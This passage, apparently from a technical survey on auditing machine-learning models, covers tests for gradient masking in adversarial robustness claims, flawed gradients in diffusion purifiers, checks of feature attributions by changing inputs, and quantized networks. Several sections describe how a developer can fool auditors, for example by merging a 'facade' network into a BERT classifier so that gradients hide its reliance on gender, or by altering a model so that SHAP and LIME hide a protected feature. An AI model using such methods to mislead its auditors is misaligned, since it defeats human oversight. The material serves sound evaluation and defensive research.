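2. Run black-box attacks alongside the white-box one. Masking is likely if a black-box attack succeeds more often, because an attacker who knows the weights has all the information that a black-box attacker has, and more. In the example, trying x + 0.3 and x − 0.3 finds the failure at 2.6 immediately.

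3. Remove the limit on the size of the change. Accuracy should then fall to 0, since the attacker could replace any image with one from another class. If it does not, the attack is failing to find changes that certainly exist. In the example, PGD keeps lowering x and never reaches a failure.

4. Test random points within the budget, 100,000 or more for an image model. Masking is likely if they include adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. In the example, one random point in four causes a failure. For images a negative result means much less, because adversarial examples can be too rare for random sampling to hit.

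5. Raise the budget in steps and plot the success rate. The rate should rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A flat or falling curve suggests masking. In the example, the success rate of PGD from 2.3 is 0 at every budget.

The second test depends on how good the black-box attack is. Xiao and colleagues relied on transfer attacks, which create adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and try them on the target. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50 percent. Attacks that query the target directly are a better check. For example, a model that rounds its final scores very finely has a gradient of zero everywhere, but an attacker can still estimate a slope from differences between the scores.

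Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) point out in *Beware the Black-Box* that a form of masking can also defeat attacks that query the model for its scores, and that attacks that use only the final label may do poorly on randomised models. They instead trained a substitute network on the target model's outputs and attacked the substitute. Of the nine defences they tested, including k-WTA, seven improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points.

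In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran several of these tests on CIFAR-10 networks and added another, which treats a large gap between a one-step attack and stronger attacks as suspicious even when the stronger attacks do better. One network, trained only on one-step attacks, scored 71 percent on unaltered images, 77 percent under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, and 88.5 percent when the budget doubled. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0. Training had made the network's gradient misleading near each image, and a larger one-step attack only made the classification easier. Another network, trained with a method called Adversarial Interpolation, kept 4 percent accuracy under an attack with an unlimited budget.

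Gomes also proposed measuring masking by the cosine similarity between the changes that a one-step attack and PGD make to the same image. At a budget of 8/255, the similarity was 0.72 for a network trained against PGD and 0.07 for the network trained on larger one-step attacks. However, it was only 0.06 for an undefended network, which PGD defeated every time. A low similarity therefore means that a single gradient is a poor guide to the best attack, and does not by itself indicate that a robustness claim is false.

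### Indicators of attack failure

The five tests detect a problem but often don't identify its cause. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six automatic checks and matches each to a remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly 0, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10 percent or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | Average over noise |
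| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimization | At least 1 percent of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The altered input fools the stand-in model but not the real one | Use a stand-in and a loss that cover the whole defence |
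| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The auditor runs the first two checks on a few inputs before the attack, because failing either one would make a full run pointless. The auditor runs the next three after the attack, and the last one if the attack still fails without explanation.

Some of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes. Silent success affected the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries. One defence based on an ensemble of networks had reported 48 percent accuracy against a 10-step attack, and 100 steps reduced this to 0. In another case, a defence compressed images as JPEG files, and its designers had attacked the network without the compression step. Putting that step back with BPDA, together with a better loss, lowered accuracy from 74 percent to 1. For k-WTA, averaging over 2,000 noisy points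 and fixing the other problems reduced accuracy from 67 percent to 9, although two indicators still showed room for improvement. (The starting accuracy differs from that of Tramèr and colleagues because the networks and tests differ.)

These checks are still needed when using standard automatic attacks. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD, a popular automatic attack, on a defence whose final layer produces numerically unstable gradients. The defence's accuracy under attack was 99 percent when AutoPGD used one loss function and 0 percent when it used another.

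The first two indicators can miss discrete components. For round(x) − 0.1x at 2.3, the gradient is −0.1 rather than 0 and the output barely changes within 0.001 of the input, so neither indicator is triggered. Only the unconstrained attack reveals the problem. The first indicator also misses code that uses an STE. Reading the code and listing its discrete steps is therefore more reliable than checking for zero gradients.

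A triggered indicator is evidence against the attack, but it does not show that the model is weak. Pintor and colleagues tested six networks with good published results, and unconstrained attacks failed on some images for all six. One of these networks came from a paper by Carmon and colleagues. Gomes tested a network from the same paper, and unconstrained PGD reduced its accuracy to 0. The difference suggests that the attack's settings may have triggered the indicator.

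### When a model passes the tests

Passing every test does not prove that the gradients are informative. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that none remain. Gomes's results include a clear example, a network trained with Feature Scatter. PGD did better than the one-step attack on this network, a larger budget lowered accuracy, and an unlimited budget lowered it to 0. A black-box attack left accuracy at 67.0 percent, almost the same as PGD's 67.5. But AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks, reduced accuracy to 39 percent.

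Recent papers still use single tests to argue that their gradients are sound. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which attacks an object detector built from spiking neurons, notes that white-box attacks worked while transfer attacks had almost no effect. White-box attacks should be the stronger of the two when gradients are not masked, but transfer attacks are often weak anyway, and the paper leaves attacks that query the model for future work. The success of its white-box attacks is better evidence that the gradients carry some information, though it does not show that following them finds the worst failures.

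*DRIFT* (2025) defends image classifiers with random filters and checks their gradients against measured changes in the loss. It compares the slope given by the gradient with the measured slope along ten random directions per image, and reports differences of roughly 0.001 to 0.01. The median length of the gradient was 1.67. In a standard 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels, a gradient of that length gives a slope of only about 0.004 along a typical random direction. Unless the reported differences are relative errors, they are about as large as the slopes themselves.

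The steps in that check were also very short. The longest, 0.01, changes a typical pixel by less than 0.00003 when spread over the whole image, far less than the gap between adjacent levels on a 256-level brightness scale. A check at this scale could miss almost every jump that an attacker might exploit. A more informative check would move along the gradient itself, by distances up to the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed.

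Automatic screening does not solve this either. The testing tool in *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) was right about masking in 92 percent of the configurations it flagged, but that figure does not measure how many masked models it missed. Talluri also concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, random and multimodal systems as well as agents.

### Incorrect gradients in diffusion-based purification

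Masking can also come from errors in the attacker's code. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image to drown out any adversarial change, then uses a neural network to remove the noise in many small steps before classification. Each step is differentiable, so an exact gradient exists. But backpropagating through a hundred steps needs too much memory, so attackers had to find workarounds.

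*ADBM* (2024) describes several flawed attempts to evaluate DiffPure, one of these defences. The first used an approximate gradient, the second differentiated a substitute for the full process, and the third computed the full gradient but used too few attack steps or random samples. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) then proposed a stronger attack and stricter scoring in *DiffHammer*. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in the DiffHammer code and in the earlier implementations meant to compute exact gradients.

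These implementations saved memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step during the backward pass. One rounding mistake probably affected several of them. The forward pass kept the time of each step in a different number format from the recomputation, so the two passes used slightly different times. On one test image, the resulting error exceeded 90 percent of the true gradient's length after 30 steps and reached 100 percent after the usual 100. Kassis and colleagues take this to mean that the computed gradient was almost perpendicular to the correct one. However, two perpendicular gradients of equal length would differ by 141 percent, so a 100 percent error could equally mean that the computed gradient was close to zero.

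A more serious mistake, in the evaluation of a defence called MimicDiffusion, was to leave out part of the chain rule. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the removal of that noise. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software does not compute by default. The attack therefore had no gradient along the only path from the input to the output. The original paper reported about 92 percent accuracy under attack. With the missing gradient restored and stricter scoring, accuracy fell to between 2.7 and 4.3 percent, depending on the classifier.

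This drop reflects both the corrected gradients and the stricter scoring, which counts an image as a failure if any one of 128 random purifications leads to a wrong answer. When the defence instead took a majority vote over the 128, its accuracy was 26 to 28 percent. The effect of the gradients alone is easier to see for DiffPure, which Kassis and colleagues also tested under the old scoring. Correct gradients lowered its accuracy from 62.11 to 48.05 percent with only ten attack steps.

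Under the stricter scoring, BPDA left DiffPure with 32.8 percent accuracy, while the supposedly exact gradient of Wang and colleagues left it with 36.9 percent. The corrected gradient left it with 17.2 percent. The attacks differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but an auditor should be suspicious when a crude approximation produces a stronger attack than a supposedly exact gradient.

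However, BPDA is not a safe replacement for the correct gradient. Against DiffPure with majority voting, attacks using BPDA left accuracy at 72.3 percent, while attacks using the corrected gradient reduced it to 39.5 percent. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that the identity is a good approximation for blurring or JPEG compression, which barely alter an image, but not for diffusion purifiers, which substantially change even clean images.

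Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits how different the image may look, rather than how much each pixel may change. It reduced the accuracy of purification defences to between 0 and 3.1 percent, even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the accuracy of two standard purifiers falls to 0 percent under this attack and reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust.

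Auditors can check memory-saving gradient code by comparing its result with ordinary backpropagation on a run short enough to fit in memory. A very short run would not have revealed the rounding mistake, because the error was negligible at first and grew with the number of steps. The comparison should therefore cover several run lengths, up to the longest that fits, to show whether the error grows.

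## Checking an attribution by changing the input

An auditor can test an attribution by changing the input and checking whether the output responds as the attribution predicts. Without this check, the attribution is untested. An attack can succeed even with a poor gradient because the attacker tests the result on the deployed model.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) measured how inaccurate a gradient can be before an attack stops working. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they computed the sign of every entry in the loss gradient, kept a random 20 percent of the signs and replaced the rest with random ones. A single step of the fast gradient sign method with these signs still made the classifier misclassify more than 60 percent of the images.

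A random sign is right half the time, so about 40 percent of the signs in this experiment were wrong. The attack tolerates these errors because it depends only on the total effect on the loss. Over the many thousands of values in an image, the effects of the random signs nearly cancel out, which leaves, to first order, about a fifth of the rise in loss that fully correct signs would produce. But an attribution with the same errors would give the wrong direction for about 40 percent of the values.

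### From attacks to attributions

The case against trusting an attribution just because its gradient works in attacks has four premises:

1. An attack needs only one altered input that makes the deployed system fail, and a forward run shows whether it has found one.
2. Its steps only have to raise the loss overall, so errors in individual entries of the gradient can cancel out.
3. An attribution makes a separate statement about each feature, so an error in one entry is an error in the result.
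4. Computing an attribution does not involve any run of the model that would expose such an error.

A surrogate gradient can be good enough for attacks and still rank features wrongly. Take the rounding model f = 2 · round(x₁) + x₂ at (0.1, 0.3), where the output is 0.3, and count any output above 0.45 as a failure. The STE gradient is (2, 1), so an attack with a budget of 0.2 per input raises both inputs and reaches (0.3, 0.5), where the output is 0.5 and the attack succeeds. The whole increase came from x₂, since 0.3 still rounds to 0, but the gradient gives x₁ twice the score of x₂.

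If the gradients are masked, a failed gradient-based search is weak evidence of safety and puts no bound on the share of points that fail. Random trials can bound that share. If n random points within the budget all pass, the share of failing points is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, or 0.003 percent for 100,000 points. Even this bound does not establish safety, because an attacker needs only one failing point.

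The best objection to this argument is that the gradient is the most faithful score, at least for some models. Potyka and colleagues prove that for a differentiable classifier with continuous inputs, any attribution that gets the direction of small changes right must agree in direction with the gradient. If its scores are also proportional to the changes in output, it is either equivalent to the gradient or based on a worse approximation of the classifier.

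The theorem does not cover models with discrete steps. For discrete features or non-differentiable models, Potyka and colleagues suggest LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs.

Even for smooth models, the guarantee holds only for small enough changes, and how small depends on the input. One of their examples is a classifier whose output rises with x². At x = −0.01 its slope is negative, so a tiny increase in x lowers the output, but any increase of more than 0.02 raises it.

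### Misleading gradients in smooth models

A developer can also make a smooth model's gradients misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) considered a developer who wants to hide from an outside auditor what a model relies on. They started with classifiers based on the language model BERT, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

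They then trained a small second network, called the facade, to have large gradients on chosen words and nearly the same output for every class. Adding the two networks' outputs gives a model whose predictions come from BERT but whose gradients come mostly from the facade. A developer can also combine the networks layer by layer, so the result runs as an ordinary, larger BERT.

The merged models made the same predictions as the originals on 99 percent of film reviews and on 98 percent of examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The plain gradient ranked the first word highest in 8.3 percent of reviews with the original review classifier and in 99.5 percent with the merged model. SmoothGrad ranked the first word highest in 98.3 percent of reviews with the merged model.

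The facade also weakened a gradient-based search that replaces words until the prediction changes. One replacement was enough for 31.7 percent of reviews before the merger, but a similar share needed two afterward.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the training data so that the classifier would rely on gender. In the original model, pronouns such as "he" and "her" received 15 percent more gradient attribution than the average token. After the merger, they received 56 percent less, although the predictions still came from the biased classifier.

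Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. It ranked the first word highest in 2.2 percent of reviews before the merger and 2.8 percent after. Wang and colleagues explain this by implementation invariance, meaning that identical functions get identical scores. The plain gradient has that property too, so completeness is probably the better explanation. Completeness requires the facade's own attributions to add up to the change in its output along the path, which is close to zero. The protection is only partial, since the figure rose to 47.8 percent when Wang and colleagues trained the original classifier to have small gradients before the merger.

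An attribution can also mislead because the auditor differentiated the wrong output. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, before applying the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

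Suppose a model has two classes with logits 3x₁ and 0. Adding 5x₂ − 3x₁ to both gives 5x₂ and 5x₂ − 3x₁. The difference is still 3x₁, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (3, 0) to (0, 5), which attributes the logit entirely to x₂, a feature with no effect on the probabilities. The gradient of the loss does not have this problem, although Srinivas and Fleuret note that a tiny, rapidly oscillating term can still distort it, as in the earlier example of x + 0.01 · sin(1000x).

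They also tested how well gradients identify pixels that have little effect on an image classifier's accuracy. They replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average value and measured the classifier's accuracy. Gradients from two networks trained to have smoother or better-behaved gradients identified these pixels better than the classifier's own gradients did. The exact gradient of the model under audit can therefore predict that model's response to larger changes less well than another model's gradient does.

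*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a different weakness of integrated gradients and Shapley values. With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, whatever the slope at x, so it cannot show whether raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks. If a method is complete and treats separate features separately, a user who has only its scores cannot be sure of doing better than guessing on such questions.

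Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, predicted the direction of the output change little better than chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

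*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that gradient rankings from ordinary image classifiers failed a test of whether they separate useful pixels from useless ones, while rankings from adversarially trained classifiers passed.

Some audits rank a model's internal components instead of its inputs, often by the size of the gradients for their weights. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) shows that these rankings depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model uses. In a language model's attention layers, multiplying one set of weights by c and a paired set by 1/c leaves the output unchanged but rescales both gradients. Kim made two versions of a sentiment classifier that gave identical predictions, then removed the 22 attention components with the lowest scores from each. The two selections differed in four components, and accuracy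 after removal was 51 percent for one version and 95 percent for the other. This rescaling does not affect input gradients.

### The finite-change procedure

A finite-change test works in the same way whether a discrete step, a facade or a poor choice of output caused the error. It has five steps:

1. Choose the features. They should be the same units that the attribution scored, such as pixels, patches, words or columns of a table. Some inputs have no intermediate values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which concerns bank forecasts, gives the examples of a replaced model and a manual adjustment, and recommends handling such changes with Shapley values instead of gradients.

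2. Choose a replacement. This can be the baseline value, a value from another real input or a shift up or down.

3. Choose a step size for each numerical feature. It should match a change that matters in use, such as the error of a sensor or the amount by which an attacker could alter a pixel.

4. Rerun the deployed function and record the output that people act on. For a classifier this is usually a probability or a decision, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logits.

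5. Compare the measured changes with the attribution, and then with a random ranking of the same features.

The comparison between attributions and measured effects should treat size and direction separately. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. For a simple linear classifier that reads the features, scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the measured effects at 0.26 in size and about zero in direction. Agreement was better when the researchers changed the features only at the token position the attribution had scored.

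A deletion test needs a random ranking for comparison because removing almost anything can lower a model's confidence. Suppose deleting the five highest-ranked words from a sentence lowers the predicted probability by 0.30. If deleting five random words lowers it by 0.28 on average, the attribution's ranking is barely better than a random one on this test. A plot of the model's output as features are deleted one by one, in ranked order and in several random orders, shows this comparison at every number of deletions.

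A harder test is to compare an attribution method with a direct search for important features that uses the same number of model runs. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) allowed each method about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. Their random search draws subsets of words, tests each one on the model and keeps the best.

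On a standard sentence-comparison dataset, removing the words chosen by random search lowered the model's confidence by 87 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for integrated gradients and 82 for LIME. Random search also beat integrated gradients on the other four datasets in the main results. It has an advantage because it selects subsets using the same measure later used to evaluate them. The result shows that 1,000 passes can often be better used to test changes to the input, though a single random ranking would not necessarily beat integrated gradients.

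### Step size

For a numerical feature, a central difference moves the input by h in each direction and divides the change in output by the distance between the two points:

[f(x₁ + h, x₂) − f(x₁ − h, x₂)] / 2h

The table applies this formula to x₁ in the rounding model at (0.6, 0.3). The measured slope for x₂ is 1 at every h.

| Half-width h | Values of x₁ compared | Change in output | Measured slope |
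|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.49 and 0.71 | 2 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 and 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.4 and 1.6 | 4 | 2 |

With h = 0.05 the test ranks x₂ first, and with h = 0.2 it ranks x₁ first by a factor of five. Both measurements are correct, so a result can't be interpreted without its step size. The slope is largest when the step barely crosses the jump, because the same change of 2 is divided by a smaller distance. Reporting the change in output next to the slope keeps readers from mistaking a slope of 9.1 for unusual importance.

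In a smooth model, the choice of step size is mainly a technical matter. Ilyas and colleagues note that smaller steps give more accurate slopes until limited precision and noise make the slopes unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues encountered this limit in their continuous networks, where the output sometimes did not change when they varied a feature by less than 1 percent of its range. In a model with jumps, different step sizes measure different things, so no single size is the accurate one. An auditor should therefore test several, including at least one large enough to cross a jump.

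### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs depends on the number of features, d, and on whether the auditor changes them singly or together.

| Test | Forward runs | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each feature once | d + 1 | 21 | 101 |
| Central difference for each feature | 2d | 40 | 200 |
| Replace every pair, in addition to single features | d(d − 1)/2 | 190 | 4,950 |
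| Estimate Shapley values from 50 random orders | 50(d − 1) + 2 | 952 | 4,952 |
| Test every subset | 2ᵈ | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |

Testing features in pairs matters when one can stand in for the other. Suppose an output is 2 whenever x₁ or x₂ exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 lowers the output by 2. Testing one feature at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. The same problem can occur with agents when two tool results contain the same fact.

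Images have too many values to test one at a time. Ilyas and colleagues describe a standard classifier with 268,203 input values, so estimating its whole gradient by finite differences takes 268,204 runs. Their best attack on the same classifier, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, needed an average of 1,117 runs when it succeeded, and it failed on 4.6 percent of images. Finding a failure can thus take far fewer runs than measuring the effect of every input value. When checking an attribution, auditors usually group pixels into patches, and the attribution must then use the same patches.

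A system with random outputs needs repeated runs. If the output of a single run has standard deviation s, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of s · √(2/n). For a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" half the time, s is 0.5, so a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 runs of the original input and 200 of each altered one.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can determine whether a feature matters by running the model enough times, provided that the output changes at no more than a known rate. A 90 percent chance of detecting an output change of more than 1 percent when the features vary by 5 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten features and, by their formula, five runs for one.

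The proof relies on a limit on how fast the output can change, so it does not cover jumps. That limit spreads any large change in output over a reasonably wide range of inputs, where random trials will probably land. A discrete system could, for example, misbehave only when x is between 0.500 and 0.501. It would then take about 2,300 random values between 0 and 1 to have the same 90 percent chance of hitting that range at least once, and a narrower range would take more.

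### Inputs unlike the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues object to finite-change tests because the output may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. This objection has drawn several replies. Sarpong and Commey share the concern and describe a model's response to such inputs as extrapolation.

Hase and colleagues reject one version of this objection. They argue that, for a particular trained model, there is no doubt that the confidence fell because someone replaced the features. Making the altered input familiar would require different training data, which would produce a different model.

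Suppose a classifier judges single words, and a test replaces each word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every score then depends on how the classifier responds to the placeholder, and that response may depend more on the classifier's random starting weights than on the training data. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned, so they would misread these scores.

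Choosing the replacement carefully reduces the problem. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and a similar model, and measured how far accuracy fell when they removed random words. Accuracy fell least when they hid the words from the model's attention layers or replaced them with BERT's standard mask token. Setting the words' embeddings to zero, a common baseline for integrated gradients, lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token.

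Averaging over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it was designed to produce realistic text. Accuracy may be an unfair measure of this method, because a plausible substitute can change the correct answer.

Developers can instead train the model on altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues added copies of the training examples with most words removed, which raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by 0.7 points. Removing the words chosen by random search lowered confidence by up to 24 points less in these models than in standard ones. Part of the apparent importance of words in standard models therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs. An outside auditor can't use this method, because retraining produces a different model from the one deployed.

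Restricting the test to realistic inputs also has a drawback. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that uses ethnicity, in a population where ethnicity and income are closely related. Realistic applicants rarely differ in one without the other, so testing only on them cannot show which of the two the model uses. Changing ethnicity alone may create an unlikely applicant, but it shows whether the model uses ethnicity.

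A dishonest developer can also exploit unrealistic test inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduces an attack by Slack and colleagues, which modifies a discriminatory model so that SHAP or LIME shows the protected feature as unimportant, while the model still makes similar, discriminatory predictions. Sarpong and Commey explain that the attack works because SHAP and LIME query the model on unrealistic inputs, where it can behave differently without affecting real cases.

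*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a measure that avoids such queries by using nearest-neighbour models, which make predictions from similar existing examples. However, this measure still can't separate features that always occur together in those examples.

The objection matters little when the auditor is searching for failures, because an attacker can submit strange inputs too. It matters more when the auditor is explaining an ordinary decision. In that case, the auditor should try at least two replacements, one of them taken from real data, and report whether the ranking changes.

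### What an audit report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It includes the exact output explained, the units scored, the baseline, the random seeds and at least one measure of faithfulness. They wrote it for differentiable models and decision trees, so it has no separate item for the rule that replaces a missing derivative. For a system with discrete components, a report should state at least the six items below. The example uses the rounding model at (0.6, 0.3), allows changes of up to 0.2 and counts an output below 1 as a failure.

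| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function differentiated | Which version of the system and which output, and whether every discrete step was in place | The deployed model with rounding; its raw output |
| Backward rule | What the software returned for each discrete step | Identity STE for the rounding |
| Baseline | The reference input, and the replacement used in the finite-change tests | (0, 0); shifts up and down |
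| Step size | Every size tested, and which one matches changes expected in use | Half-widths of 0.05 and 0.2; an attacker can make changes of 0.2 |
| Masking tests | Which tests the auditor ran, and their results | The exact gradient found no failure, but 25 percent of random points failed; the STE found a failure at (0.4, 0.1) |
| Agreement with finite changes | Measured changes next to the scores, with a random ranking for comparison | Measured slopes were (0, 1) at 0.05 and (5, 1) at 0.2; the STE gradient of (2, 1) ranks the features correctly only at 0.2, and a random ranking is right half the time |

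If the auditor could not run the deployed function, the last item is missing, and the report should present the scores as describing the substitute model.

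## Auditing quantized networks

A quantized network stores its numbers with fewer bits than the network it came from. With n bits a number can take 2ⁿ values, so 8 bits allow 256 values and 4 bits allow only 16. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, used a common scheme that rounds a value x between 0 and 1 to

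Q(x) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

With 2 bits, the only possible results are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

Post-training quantization applies this kind of rounding to a finished network without retraining it, using a small sample of data to choose the range and spacing of the allowed values. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding from the start of training. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) describes using the rounded weights in the forward pass and the STE in the backward pass. According to *StableQAT* (2026), the mismatch between the STE and real rounding makes this training unstable, especially at very low bit widths.

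With either method, an auditor needs to know whether the quantized network's own gradients are informative, and whether the findings of any earlier audit of the full-precision network hold for the quantized one.

### Binary networks that seemed robust

Binary networks are the extreme case of quantization because their weights can only be +1 or −1. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, some with binary weights and others with binary weights and activations, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Full-precision versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, two standard image classifiers, kept almost no accuracy, while a ResNet-18 with binary weights kept 26.98 percent accuracy and a VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78.01 percent. When PGD was restarted from 20 random points, the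 two binary networks still kept 17.91 and 59.26 percent, respectively.

Two of the usual tests revealed gradient masking. Adversarial images made on a full-precision network fooled the binary networks more often than PGD run directly on them, and giving PGD more steps did not help. But a larger perturbation budget did lower accuracy, so an auditor who ran only that test would have missed the masking.

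Gupta and Ajanthan then multiplied the logits by a positive constant before the softmax and ran PGD again. Accuracy fell to 0.00 percent for the ResNet-18 and to 0.01 or 0.02 percent for the VGG-16, depending on how they chose the constant. The scaling doesn't change the network's predictions, because it preserves the order of the logits.

The chain rule explains why this works. Let a be the vector of logits, p = softmax(a) the probabilities, and y a vector with 1 for the correct class k and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

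L = −log pₖ = −aₖ + log Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to aⱼ is pⱼ − yⱼ, so the input gradient is

∇ₓL = (p − y)ᵀ J

where the Jacobian J holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every input value. When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, p is almost equal to y and the first factor is almost zero, whatever J contains. The softmax is then said to be saturated.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a logit of 200 and the others 0. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so these probabilities round to 0, the gradient is exactly 0 and PGD does not change the input. Multiplying the logits by 0.03 lowers the correct logit to 6 and its probability to 0.978. The first factor is then −0.022 for the correct class and about 0.0024 for each of the others, which is large enough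 for PGD to use.

A small but nonzero gradient would not stop PGD, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements fit this. The average length of p − y was 0.0062 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and 0.0091 for the full-precision version. PGD defeated the full-precision version every time, so the average size of p − y does not explain why it sometimes failed on the binary one. But the gradient's sign vector had an average length of 43.9 for the binary network, compared with about 55 if none of its 3,072 entries were zero. If each image's gradient was either all zeros or had no zeros, about 21 percent of images had an all-zero gradient. PGD failed on 29 percent of the binary network's correctly classified images with one random start and on 19 percent with twenty.

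Exact zeros are not the whole story. A ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations had almost none, yet it kept 8.57 percent accuracy until the logits were rescaled. The rest of the explanation may be that rescaling also changes the gradient's direction. The gradient can be written as

∇ₓL = Σ pⱼ · ∇ₓ(aⱼ − aₖ), summed over the wrong classes j

In a saturated network, nearly all the weight in this sum goes to the runner-up class. A smaller multiplier spreads the weight over the other wrong classes, some of which may be easier to reach.

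A poorly chosen multiplier can weaken the attack. With a fixed multiplier of 0.1, an adversarially trained binary network's accuracy under PGD rose from 41.34 to 54.22 percent. Gupta and Ajanthan propose two methods for choosing the multiplier. One sets it to the inverse of the average factor by which J stretches a change in the input, and lowers it further if the correct class would still have a probability above 0.99. The other tries 100 values for each image and keeps the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to the input. Both methods lowered accuracy only slightly, from 41.34 to about 40.7 percent, which suggests that this network's robustness was mostly real.

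Rounding does not cause this kind of masking. In the first network only the weights are rounded, so the output is continuous in the image and its gradient needs no surrogate. Full-precision networks can saturate too. Rescaling reduced a full-precision ResNet-50's accuracy under a one-step attack from 21.64 to 5.70 percent. Binary weights probably make saturation more likely because a weight of ±1 can't be small. The average stretching factor of J was 35 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and 8 for the full-precision one. Binary classifiers for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors, and Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in these classifiers.

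The gradient of a logit avoids the problem because it is a row of J, without the factor p − y. AutoPGD with a loss based on differences between logits reduced the VGG-16's accuracy from 78.01 to 0.38 percent without any rescaling. In attribution, the gradient of a class probability saturates just as the loss gradient does, and the map may be blank or numerical noise. A developer can change the gradient of a single logit by adding the same function to every logit, a weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret identified. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids this weakness too, because anything added to both logits cancels.

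Saturation also distorts gradient-based robustness estimates such as the CLEVER score, which approximates how far an input must move before the prediction changes. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, rescaling lowered the score from 0.86 to as low as 0.35.

### Networks with rounded activations

Rounding activations introduces discontinuities between the input and the output, and Bernhard and colleagues concluded that this causes severe gradient masking. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with either the weights alone or both the weights and activations rounded to 1 to 4 bits. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly under four attacks.

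| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, a repeated fast gradient sign method | 7 | 7 | 66 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, a gradient attack on the logits | 3 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| SPSA, which estimates slopes by shifting all pixels at once | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ZOO, which estimates slopes one pixel at a time | 0 | 0 | 56 | 73 |

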